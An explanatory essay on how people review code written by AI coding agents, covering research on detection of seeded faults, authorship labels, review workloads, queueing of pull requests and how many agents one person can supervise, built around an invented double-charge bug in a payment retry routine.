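In code review, unlike in traffic, a question can give away the fault because the reviewer can go back and look for it. Once somebody asks Owen about a lost reply, he will search the same 66 lines for it. The researchers should therefore question each reviewer only once about a change, and interrupt different groups after, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes. The share of correct answers in each group would show how understanding grows. To test whether delegation makes people lose track, the researchers could ask the same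 questions of people who had instructed the agent and people who had written the code by hand.

Hiding the code also means the test partly measures memory. A good reviewer might forget a function's name because it is easy to look up. Asking what the code does would reduce this problem, and letting half of each group keep the code in view would show how much memory still affects the results.

There doesn't appear to be a published SAGAT test of code review, although an older or less well-known one may exist. Schutz and colleagues use situation awareness to explain their results but didn't measure it. Long and colleagues had developers rate their own awareness, which is a weak substitute for a test because confidence is so unreliable. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to such a test because they knew where every fault was and whether each participant had fixed it, but they didn't test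 what participants understood when they handed over the code.

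## Why do some reviews catch faults that others miss?

Suppose two of Owen's colleagues each spend 20 minutes on Ruth's 66 lines, and only one notices where the agent creates the key. They had the same diff and the same amount of time, so the difference could come from how complex the code is, what the page shows about its author, which file they read first or what they already know about payments. Researchers have tested several of these explanations, but some studies measured what reviewers thought of the code rather than whether they found its faults.

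### Counting right and wrong decisions

To find out how many faults reviewers miss, a researcher has to know how many there were. The usual method is to plant some, called seeded faults, and calculate:

**detection rate = seeded faults found ÷ seeded faults present**

A detection rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who refuses every change lets no fault through. Researchers therefore also need to count how often reviewers refuse changes that were fine. In this invented example, three reviewers each judge the same 100 changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault:

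| Reviewer | Faulty changes refused (of 20) | Correct changes approved (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Refuses everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reads carefully | 14 | 74 | 88 |

The reviewer who approves everything makes 80 right decisions, only eight fewer than the careful one, because most of the changes were fine. The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. Wrongly refusing a change might delay the shop by a day, while wrongly approving Ruth's change could lead the shop to charge hundreds of customers twice.

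A reviewer can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. If Owen had refused the agent's first version because he thought five attempts were too many, a researcher counting decisions would have credited him with stopping a faulty change, even though he didn't know it could charge people twice. Researchers would discover this if they asked reviewers to mark the faulty line, or hid the code and asked what happens after a lost reply.

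Seeded faults are also limited to the mistakes researchers thought to plant. A wrong variable name, for example, is easy to plant and sits on a single line, but a reviewer who is good at spotting such errors may still miss a case that the code doesn't handle. It can also be hard to say which changes are correct. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

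### What comments and approval times leave out

Outside experiments, nobody has a full list of the faults, and counting comments is a limited substitute for counting the faults reviewers catch. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code, one with four seeded faults, two with two each and one with none. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with seeded faults. The researchers then required at least one comment from everyone who took part later, which affected 804 of the 1,788 reviews.

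A rule like that guarantees a comment, but one comment about a double charge is more useful than nine about variable names. Butler and colleagues analysed the number of comments and participants' ratings of the code, but did not report how many seeded faults participants found. Their results therefore show what influences reviewers' opinions, which may differ from what helps them find faults.

The length of a review is a poor measure of how careful it was. A colleague who remembers an old incident could reject a change within five minutes, and someone who isn't paying attention could approve it just as quickly. A long review might mean that the reviewer read carefully or that they spent part of the time on something else.

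Acceptance rates also depend on which changes researchers include. Many studies of AI-written changes use AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies based on AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about how large AI-written changes are, how often people accept them and how much effort they take to review, depending on the agents and projects researchers selected and the thresholds they set. A project may also accept nearly everything because its developers check the code before they open a pull request. In that case, researchers can learn little about the later review from the high acceptance rate.

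### Complex code leads to more wrong acceptances

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, counted wrong decisions directly. Each of their 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub, a reviewer can accept such an edit with one click. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI.

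The researchers knew whether each revision was correct, so they could sort the decisions into three groups. Accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one was "appropriate compliance". Accepting an incorrect one was "over-compliance", and rejecting a correct one was "under-compliance".

Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance doesn't measure how large the increase was.

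Singh and colleagues had predicted this result. They reasoned that complex code takes more mental effort and leaves reviewers less certain, which would make them rely more on the suggestion. A simpler explanation is that faults are harder to see in complex code, and a reviewer who sees no fault in a suggestion has little reason to reject it. If reviewers are taking a shortcut, more time or a reminder to check might help, but if they can't follow the code, they may need help from somebody who can.

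Comparing a program's old and new behaviour is hard even for people who are trying to do it. Case, Ore and Stolee describe earlier research in which students judged whether a change preserved a program's behaviour and were right only 44% of the time. They suspected that the tasks' complexity had made students look worse at this than they are.

Singh's experiment controlled who appeared to have written a revision, but in real projects, people's and agents' suggestions also differ in content. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted code suggestions from human reviewers at a rate 39.9 percentage points higher than suggestions from AI reviewers. This was partly because some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. In a sample of AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, incorrect code was the most common reason, at 28.7%. The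 gap therefore doesn't measure how much developers distrust AI itself.

The AI suggestions that developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the suggestions they adopted from people. If complexity makes wrong acceptances more likely, as Singh's experiment indicates, each of these AI suggestions could make the next review slightly harder. Neither group of researchers tested this.

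### Whether it matters that the label says AI

Developers say they treat AI-written changes more strictly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports how willing practitioners were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when the change was AI-written and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The paper treats these differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

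In Singh's experiment, the label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Labels could still have an effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 96 people judged an incorrect revision under each label, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

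Butler's experiment was larger, though it measured opinions. Half of the code was labelled "AI was used to assist with code generation", and the other half was labelled as written without AI. The researchers rotated these labels across the four pieces of code. Engineers rated the author's competence 0.03 standard deviations lower when the code was labelled as AI-assisted (95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher). A standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings, so this difference is tiny, and it could easily be due to chance.

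Some participants may have overlooked the AI label. Butler and colleagues never asked everyone directly whether they had noticed it, but they did search participants' optional written feedback for mentions of AI. They found them in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 about the rest, so at least some people had noticed the label.

Two earlier experiments did find that students reviewed code differently when told that a machine had written it. In 2020, Huang, Leach and colleagues used eye tracking and brain imaging while 37 students reviewed pull requests whose apparent author was a man, a woman or a machine. Rahman and colleagues report that students accepted the machine's changes less often, though the association was small. In 2024, Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair code written by a language model, but told only some of them its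 source. Those who were told put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

| Experiment | Participants | What the label described | What participants did | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) | 37 students | An automated repair tool | Accepted or rejected changes | Slightly fewer acceptances |
| Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) | 28 students | A language model | Checked and repaired code | More checking, better performance |
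| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | A person who had used AI | Rated code and its author | None detected |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | A person or an AI | Accepted or rejected a revision | None supported |

Differences in task could explain much of this. Tang's participants could investigate and rewrite code they didn't trust, so their suspicion could improve the result. Singh's participants had to decide whether to accept a revision, and they could look at it for longer and still reach the same decision. A label may affect how people work more readily than what they decide, which would also fit the eye-tracking experiment with the invented tool CodeForgeAI, in which people looked at labelled code for longer without reading it more closely.

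Familiarity with AI may also matter. The machine in the 2020 experiment was a program-repair tool that predated modern language models, and few students would have had much reason to trust it. Butler's experiment took place in October and November 2025, and 97.8% of its participants used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI rated authors who used it 0.46 standard deviations less competent, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had adopted it. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has given the same task to the same kind of people while changing only one of these conditions.

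The age of the models matters most for Tang's experiment, because its participants worked on code that a model had actually written, no later than spring 2024. Today's agents may make different mistakes. The results of the other three depended on what people believed about AI at the time. None of the four shows how experienced reviewers would judge a large change that a current agent wrote by itself. Butler's label, for instance, left a named person responsible for the code.

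Butler's participants rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when it appeared to come from a principal engineer rather than a beginner, and rated the author's competence 0.18 higher. Senior reviewers were no less affected than junior ones. The author's job title didn't affect the number of comments, so a team that looked only at comment counts would have missed the bias.

People often don't notice that details such as the author's profile picture influence them. In an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues, every participant looked at the picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

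### Memory, file order and what reviewers look for

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether people with greater working memory, the capacity to hold one piece of information while dealing with another, are better reviewers. The 50 participants, mostly professional developers, took a memory test and reviewed one small and two larger changes with seeded faults.

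Participants with more working memory found more of the "delocalised" faults, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining pieces of code from different places. The association was moderate, and it almost disappeared for other faults. This makes sense because a reviewer can see a wrong symbol on one line without remembering anything from another file. The researchers measured working memory but could not assign it, so a related trait, such as general skill, might explain part of the association. Participants also found a larger share of the faults in the small change.

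The order of the files can also matter. GitHub normally lists them alphabetically, so a file's name affects how early reviewers see it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments. Reviewers may have run out of energy or patience, or they may have already made their point and not repeated it further down.

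The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change with two seeded faults in different files. Half saw one of these files first and the other last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order. Position made no difference for one fault, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who find a fault divided by the number who miss it. For example, if half of reviewers found the fault when its file came first (odds of 1), about 26% would find it when the file came last (odds of 0.36).

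The two results suggest that only some faults are obvious enough for a tired reviewer to catch. But the experiment included only two faults, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a given fault is one of them.

Reviewers also miss faults because they are looking for something else. For *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked 150 people to review a change that contained security vulnerabilities, weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Some received ordinary instructions, and others were told to focus on security. The instruction to focus on security raised the likelihood of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. A sentence of instructions can't have taught reviewers much about security, so many of those who missed a vulnerability under ordinary instructions must have had the skill to find it.

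An instruction like this is only useful if it names the right kind of fault. A reviewer looking for security flaws might miss an ordinary mistake in the business logic. A useful experiment would test whether a narrow instruction reduces the number of other faults that reviewers find.

There is less experimental evidence on familiarity with the code, even though Microsoft's developers considered it so important. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that participants in review studies often read small changes from systems they don't know, without a real purpose or an author to talk to. These conditions make a fair comparison easier, but they also exclude the knowledge a long-serving reviewer like Owen has of the system. Researchers can't randomly assign someone five years of experience with a payment service, but they could ask a company's developers to review code with seeded faults,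 both in programs they maintain and in programs they don't, and compare each developer's results on the two.

### Do reviewers prefer redundant code?

Knowledge of the wider codebase also helps reviewers catch code that repeats something the program can already do. A mistake in repeated code has to be fixed in every copy, and a developer who fixes one may not know about the others. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents write more redundant code than people, yet reviewers react to it more favourably. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

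To measure redundancy, they used 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. A language model for code turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. Functions that do similar things should have similar vectors even when their wording differs. The researchers compared every new function in a pull request with every function that was already in the codebase, and kept the highest similarity:

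**redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function**

If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches have similarities of 0.2 and 0.7, it scores 0.7, because the researchers wanted to catch the worst case of duplication. They used another program to exclude functions that a developer had only moved or renamed. On average, agents' pull requests scored 0.29 and people's scored 0.15, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups differed little on ordinary measures of length and complexity.

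The score takes the highest value among the functions a pull request adds, so a pull request with more new functions has more chances to score highly. Agents might therefore score higher partly because they add more functions. Two functions can also resemble each other for good reasons, such as when they send similar requests to different services. The researchers acknowledge that the result comes from one project in one programming language.

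Huang and colleagues measured reviewers' reactions using comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests across popular Python projects, excluding comments written by bots. A language model scored each comment for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality, and the researchers averaged the scores for each pull request. Most comments were neutral, on both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers summarise this as a more neutral or positive response to agents, although the higher sadness scores don't fit that description.

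The data don't show that reviewers react more favourably to redundant code. The researchers compared agents with people on redundancy and then on the tone of comments, mostly using different pull requests for the two comparisons. They didn't check whether the redundant changes received the friendlier comments. The averages could look the same even if reviewers complained about every redundant function an agent wrote and were pleasant about all its other work.

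Tone is also a poor measure of approval. A reviewer might write "This duplicates the helper in the billing module, please remove it", which is neutral in tone but catches a fault. People may be less angry with an agent simply because it isn't a person. Huang and colleagues warn that the model that scored the comments could misread technical language because it learned from general English. Tone also can't be measured when reviewers leave no comments, and only 22% of the agents' pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied had a comment from a reviewer.

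A better test would use the content of the comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examines how often reviewers point an author to existing code outside the change. They do this more often in larger codebases, for both agents' and people's pull requests. If agents overlook more existing code than people do and reviewers notice, the increase should be steeper for agents. The evidence for that was weak and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. More than half of the comments in the agent group were on pull requests that developers opened under their own accounts, and those developers may have told the agent about code it would otherwise have missed.

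Huang and colleagues therefore have good reason to suspect that agents duplicate code in at least one project, but it is not yet known whether reviewers miss the duplication. Researchers could test this by adding functions that repeat existing ones to some pull requests and counting how many reviewers object.

### How hard the double charge is to see

Ruth's change is simple by most measures. The retry routine is 24 lines long, and the loop and the key are close together, so Owen doesn't have to remember much from one file to the next. These are good conditions for finding an ordinary slip. But he can recognise this fault only if he knows that a payment can succeed without a reply. If he has never learned that, simple code and a good memory won't help him.

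The order of the files might make the fault slightly harder to catch. If their names begin with "charge", "retry", "settings" and "tests", GitHub will show the tests last. Owen would already have read a sensible-looking routine before he reached the tests, where he could discover that the stand-in never loses a reply. He would also have to notice that something is missing from the file, which is probably harder than noticing an error in it.

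A label saying that an AI wrote the code probably wouldn't change his decision. It might make him look at the loop longer, but that would help only if he spent the extra time thinking about failures. If the page also showed that Ruth was a principal engineer, he might rate the code slightly too highly.

If someone asked Owen whether a customer could ever pay twice, he would have a good chance of finding the answer. That question would help much more than an instruction to look for security faults, which could send him in the wrong direction, since the double charge doesn't need an attacker. But whoever asked it would have to know that retries can cause double charges, and Ruth didn't think of that when she wrote her request.

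Duplicate retry code could make the fault both more serious and easier to find. Suppose the shop's checkout program already tries each payment three times with the same key, and the agent didn't notice. Each of those tries would call the new routine, which makes three attempts of its own (the agent cut it from five after Owen's comment). If the new routine ignored the checkout program's key and created a new one for each attempt, one purchase could lead to nine requests with nine different keys, and in the worst case to nine charges. Owen couldn't see this from the 66 lines alone. But if he searched the codebase for "retry" and compared the two routines, he would see that the older one creates its key before the loop begins, and he would probably wonder why.

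## What happens when agents write more changes than people can read?

Ruth's agent wrote her change in twenty minutes, and her colleagues have agents too, so more changes arrive while Owen is reading one. The more there are, the less time he can give to each. If Ruth's were the only one waiting, he could search the codebase for "retry", find the older routine and spend an afternoon thinking about lost replies.

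### A company that asked for twice as much

He et al. followed one company through such an increase. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company, which sells software to other businesses, did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

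The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Monthly output rose from an average of 5,246 changed lines per developer to 12,505. At the careful rate of 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's output would have taken 26 hours a month before the increase and 63 hours after it. Some of those lines are in files that nobody needs to read closely, but reading even half of them would still take a colleague about 31 hours a month.

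With more developers at work as well, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many changes for each reviewer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (at least one human comment) | 39% | 21% |
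| A silent approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes that got a substantive review rose even though their share fell. Suppose the company had 100 changes at the start and 310 at the end. By these shares, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, silent approvals from 50 to about 155, and changes that no person reviewed from 11 to about 99. The extra reviewers could account for roughly all of the increase in substantive reviews. This is consistent with the company's records for individuals, which show that the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

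### Slower reviews behind a faster average

At He's company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge or closure. They took 22% longer when measured from the first commit, although the coding itself was slightly quicker. They also received about 9% more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision.

The researchers took this to mean that reviewers engaged more with AI-written changes, since code authors weren't doing more rework. That may be right, but the delay could also be time spent waiting. AI-written changes were no less likely than others to receive a human review, so people seem to have cut back on reviewing both kinds.

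A manager watching the company's overall speed could easily have missed the problem. He et al. tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first code to merge, the time within which nine in ten merged changes were finished. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026, as if reviewers had caught up. For changes with a substantive review, though, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because the share of merged changes with a substantive review fell from a peak of 48% before the target to 21% at the end.

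### Why steady reverts don't show that quality held

With less human review, the company might have merged more faults. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the period studied than at the start.

The researchers also looked for hurried repairs. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than other developers to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general. The small remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower or less visible damage is possible.

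Ruth's change shows how a serious fault can escape both measures. The misplaced key does no harm until a reply goes missing, which may take more than the 7 or 14 days that the researchers checked. When customers complain, a developer will probably move one line out of the loop instead of reverting all 66, because the shop still wants retries. If Owen makes that repair, it won't count as a hurried fix either, because the researchers counted only fixes by the original author. The refunds would appear in the customer support records, which weren't part of the study.

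The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests. A company that went from 10 reverts in 1,000 changes to 14 in 1,800 would see the share fall from 1% to 0.8%, but it would have four more failures to deal with. A revert also happens only if somebody notices the fault, which is less likely when fewer people have read the code.

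Tracing bugs back to particular changes gives more direct evidence. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents did mostly repetitive, well-structured tasks, and both groups contained only changes that somebody had decided to merge. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company starts merging changes it would once have questioned.

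### Review times at other companies and in open source

He and colleagues studied one company with unusually generous conditions. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies with over 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Their data came from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for analysing developers' work. They compared each company before and after it adopted AI tools, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After agents arrived, the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled.

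LinearB, another seller of such software, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports the results alongside a LinearB product meant to solve the problem found in the analysis, so the company had an interest in finding that problem.

Studies of public GitHub projects have found different results. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a collection of pull requests by agents, and measured how long they stayed open. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* tracked changes by agents and people month by month from about May 2025.

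| Source | Period timed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | First human review to merge or closure | AI-written and other changes by the same author in the same month | About 20% longer for AI |
| Chen and Stratton, in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* | Submission to merge | Companies before and after they adopted agents | Average rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
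| LinearB, in ETN | Wait for review | Agents' changes and others | More than five times as long for agents |
| *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* | Submission to merge or closure | OpenAI Codex's changes and people's | About ten times faster for Codex |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Time to merge | Agents' and people's merged changes | Lower median for agents in every month |

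The increase Chen and Stratton report, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, is 49%. TechRadar's opening summary gives 49% as the rise in comments, but the body of its article gives 35%, as do UA.News and Infobae. People may account for little of that rise, because AI reviewers left 23.3% of all comments by March 2026. If the 35% includes AI comments and there were almost none before, people's comments per change rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

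An earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. When Jellyfish announced it, the firm said pull requests were moving faster, both in its data and in its customers' experience. Companies were then using more assistants that complete a person's code and fewer agents that submit their own. That difference might explain the reversal, but so might the larger sample.

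### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from changes that nobody reviews. In this invented example, agents and people each submit 100 changes to a project:

| | Merged within a minute, with no review | Merged after a review | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes | 60 | 40, each after 30 hours | 1 minute |
| People's changes | 20 | 80, each after 24 hours | 24 hours |

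Agents' changes have a far lower median time to merge, even though a reviewed one takes 25% longer than a person's. A researcher would correctly report that agents are faster if they timed every change, but slower if they started timing at the first human review. This is because a change without a review has no pickup time or elapsed review time, so it is left out of those two measures but still lowers the median time to merge.

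Many changes written by agents in public projects get no human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, excluding small personal projects, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. People had reviewed 38.7% of Codex's changes and 87.5% of Cursor's. The figures for each agent are rough because the 230 changes were split between six agents. Votazz's *ai code review bottleneck* (2026), a blog post, cites a study of AIDev in which 61% of agents' pull requests received no review at all before merging or closing. *3100 Opinions* found that agents' changes were reviewed less often than people's, though the gap was narrowing.

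Someone may have read the code even when no review is recorded. Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 pull requests by agents according to who had reviewed them. The reviewer was usually one developer working alone, according to Note's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. If Ruth ran a hobby project alone, she might read the agent's code in her editor, open a pull request to keep a tidy record and merge it ten seconds later. GitHub would show an instant merge without a review. If she worked at a company that required a colleague's approval, the same change would have to wait for it. Public projects and companies therefore differ in how people use pull requests, as well as in how quickly they review them.

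Larger changes also take people longer to read. After June 2025, AI-written changes at the company in the study by He and colleagues had about 56% more changed lines than comparable changes. Jellyfish had earlier found 18% more code in AI-assisted changes, and LinearB found that large AI-assisted changes were 2.6 times as big as large changes made without AI. On GitHub, by contrast, Codex's changes tend to be small. A simple comparison of agents with people mixes the effect of size with any effect of who wrote the code. He and colleagues held size constant, so their 20% figure excludes its effect.

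Pickup time explains some of the gap between companies. AI-written changes waited only about 15% longer than people's to be picked up at He's company, but five times as long in LinearB's data. ETN's article attributes the delay to missing ownership, since nobody may be responsible for getting an agent's change reviewed. Ruth can walk over to Owen's desk and ask him to look at her change, but when an agent starts work automatically on a bug report, there is no one to do that. LinearB's other figures fit this explanation. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents' changes in that time.

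Chen and Stratton's 49% and the 20% from He and colleagues measure different things. The 20% comes from comparing changes made in the same month, which all had to wait for the same busy reviewers. If the volume of AI-written changes delays every change by two days, that comparison shows no difference, but comparing the company before and after it adopted agents would show the full two days. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how much agents slow a company's reviews overall. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because other things may have changed at the company when it adopted agents.

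Researchers also disagree about whether AI-written code goes through more rounds of revision. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when they reviewed AI-written code. He and colleagues found no increase. One possible reason for the extra rounds is outdated documentation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agents often failed to update all the comments and documents that described the code they had changed, and that people put effort into correcting them. At He's company, the developers who had prompted the agents may have corrected these before asking for a review.

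### More code without much more software

If review holds changes back, companies should produce much more code but only a little more finished software. Chen and Stratton found that lines of code rose by 30% after companies adopted agents, but they found no statistically significant change in the rate at which companies completed tasks and major features. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Once developers were using autonomous agents, they made 180% more commits (saved code changes) than without AI, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%.

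Chen and Stratton blame review for the gap. The longer time to merge supports them but doesn't rule out other causes. Jellyfish suggests that the slowest step may be deciding what to build, or that developers use the time saved to test their code more thoroughly. Developers could also be writing code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that only they use. Faster review would then do little to increase the number of features that reach customers. Infobae reports that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink considerably if AI-written code improves enough to need less human checking, but that they have not seen this happen yet.

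### How quickly a queue grows

A reviewer's load is the share of their reviewing time that incoming changes take up:

**load = changes per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers**

Suppose the shop has five reviewers, an average review takes half an hour, and six changes arrive every hour. The load is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 5, or 60%. If agents raise the number of changes to 9.5 an hour, the load is 95%. The reviewers can still keep up on average, but changes wait much longer.

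To estimate the wait, suppose that each reviewer looks after one part of the codebase and has a separate queue. If changes arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory applies:

**average wait = hours per review × load ÷ (1 − load)**

| Changes per hour | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 45 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 2 hours |
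| 9 | 90% | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 9 hours 30 minutes |

The number of changes rises by 58% between the first row and the last, but the wait becomes almost 13 times as long because a busy reviewer has little spare time to recover from a delay. A reviewer who spends two hours on a difficult change instead of the usual half hour falls 90 minutes behind. At 60% load, the reviewer has 24 spare minutes in every hour and catches up in under four hours. At 95% load, the reviewer has three spare minutes in every hour and needs 30 hours to catch up.

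These waits are measured in hours of reviewing, and few developers review all day. If each person reviews for two hours a day, and changes arrive at these rates for every hour the team sets aside for review, a wait of nine and a half hours lasts nearly five working days.

The shop could shorten the queue by letting any reviewer take any change. Under the same assumptions, the average wait would fall to about 4 minutes at 60% load and 1 hour 45 minutes at 95%, because no change would wait for Owen while another reviewer was free. But that reviewer might be the one from the warehouse team, who doesn't know what a lost reply is.

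Faulty changes add to the load as well. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI gives people more output to inspect and also more output that fails when somebody looks closely. When a reviewer sends a change back, it returns and needs another review. Suppose eight new changes arrive every hour and each return takes as long to review as a new change:

| Share of reviews that send the change back | Reviews needed per hour | Load | Average wait |
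|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 80% | 2 hours |
| 10% | 8.9 | 89% | 4 hours |
| 20% | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Doubling the share from 10% to 20%, close to the increase that Chen and Stratton found, is enough to overwhelm this team even if the number of new changes stays the same. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because a second look is often quicker than the first.

At 100% load or more, the review queue never stabilizes, so the team has to find more reviewers, spend less time on each change, leave some changes unreviewed or refuse some. If the reviewers at He's company had started at 60% load, doubling the number of changes per reviewer would have raised it to 120%. The company did some of each, but mostly it moved review to automation and let silent approvals increase.

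Whether a team is overloaded also depends on how thoroughly it reviews changes. Votazz relays an example from the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer of a team with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers, a situation described as "unsustainable no matter how you look at it". At 20 minutes per change, each reviewer's five daily changes would take an hour and forty minutes. At the 75 minutes that a careful review of Ruth's change might need, they would take more than six hours, leaving little time to write software or think about what to build.

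### How many agents can one person supervise?

Ruth could keep the queue short by starting only as many agents as she can follow. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, called this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended and how much attention it then needs:

**fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1**

If an agent works alone for 40 minutes and Ruth needs 20 minutes to review its work and give it a new task, she can keep three agents busy, a fan-out of 40 ÷ 20 + 1. She deals with the first agent from 9:00 to 9:20, the second until 9:40 and the third until 10:00, when the first one finishes its next task.

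This schedule leaves Ruth no spare time, so her load is 100%. If one review takes an hour, the other agents finish and sit idle. That wastes some computing time but does no other harm, because idle agents don't add to the pile of unread changes. The pile grows if she gives them new tasks before reading their last changes. Three agents is therefore the most she can supervise under ideal conditions, and a sensible plan would use fewer.

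The formula also implies that faster agents reduce the fan-out. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes instead of 40, the fan-out falls from three to 1.5, because each agent needs Ruth again sooner and she can still finish no more than three reviews an hour. Longer tasks allow more agents, but they tend to produce larger changes, which take longer to review. The agent worked on the payment change for 20 minutes and a careful review takes 75, so the fan-out is less than 1.3 and Ruth couldn't keep up with a second agent doing similar work.

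Switching between agents takes time too. The developers who forgot what they had asked one agent to do while they worked with another had to remind themselves before they could judge the result. If remembering takes five minutes per review, attention time rises from 20 minutes to 25, and the fan-out falls to 2.6.

### Approving out of habit

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command, delete a file or connect to the internet. Each request is a small review that a person has a few seconds to complete. Three agents that each ask ten times an hour would interrupt Ruth every two minutes, and they would run unattended for far less than 40 minutes at a time.

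Nearly all of these requests are likely to be harmless. If Ruth has approved 299 of them without trouble, she has good reason to expect the 300th to be fine and little reason to read it closely. She may start approving requests before she finishes reading them. She could also give the agents blanket permission, and at least admit how little she was checking. Either way, the requests no longer protect her from the one command that deletes the wrong files.

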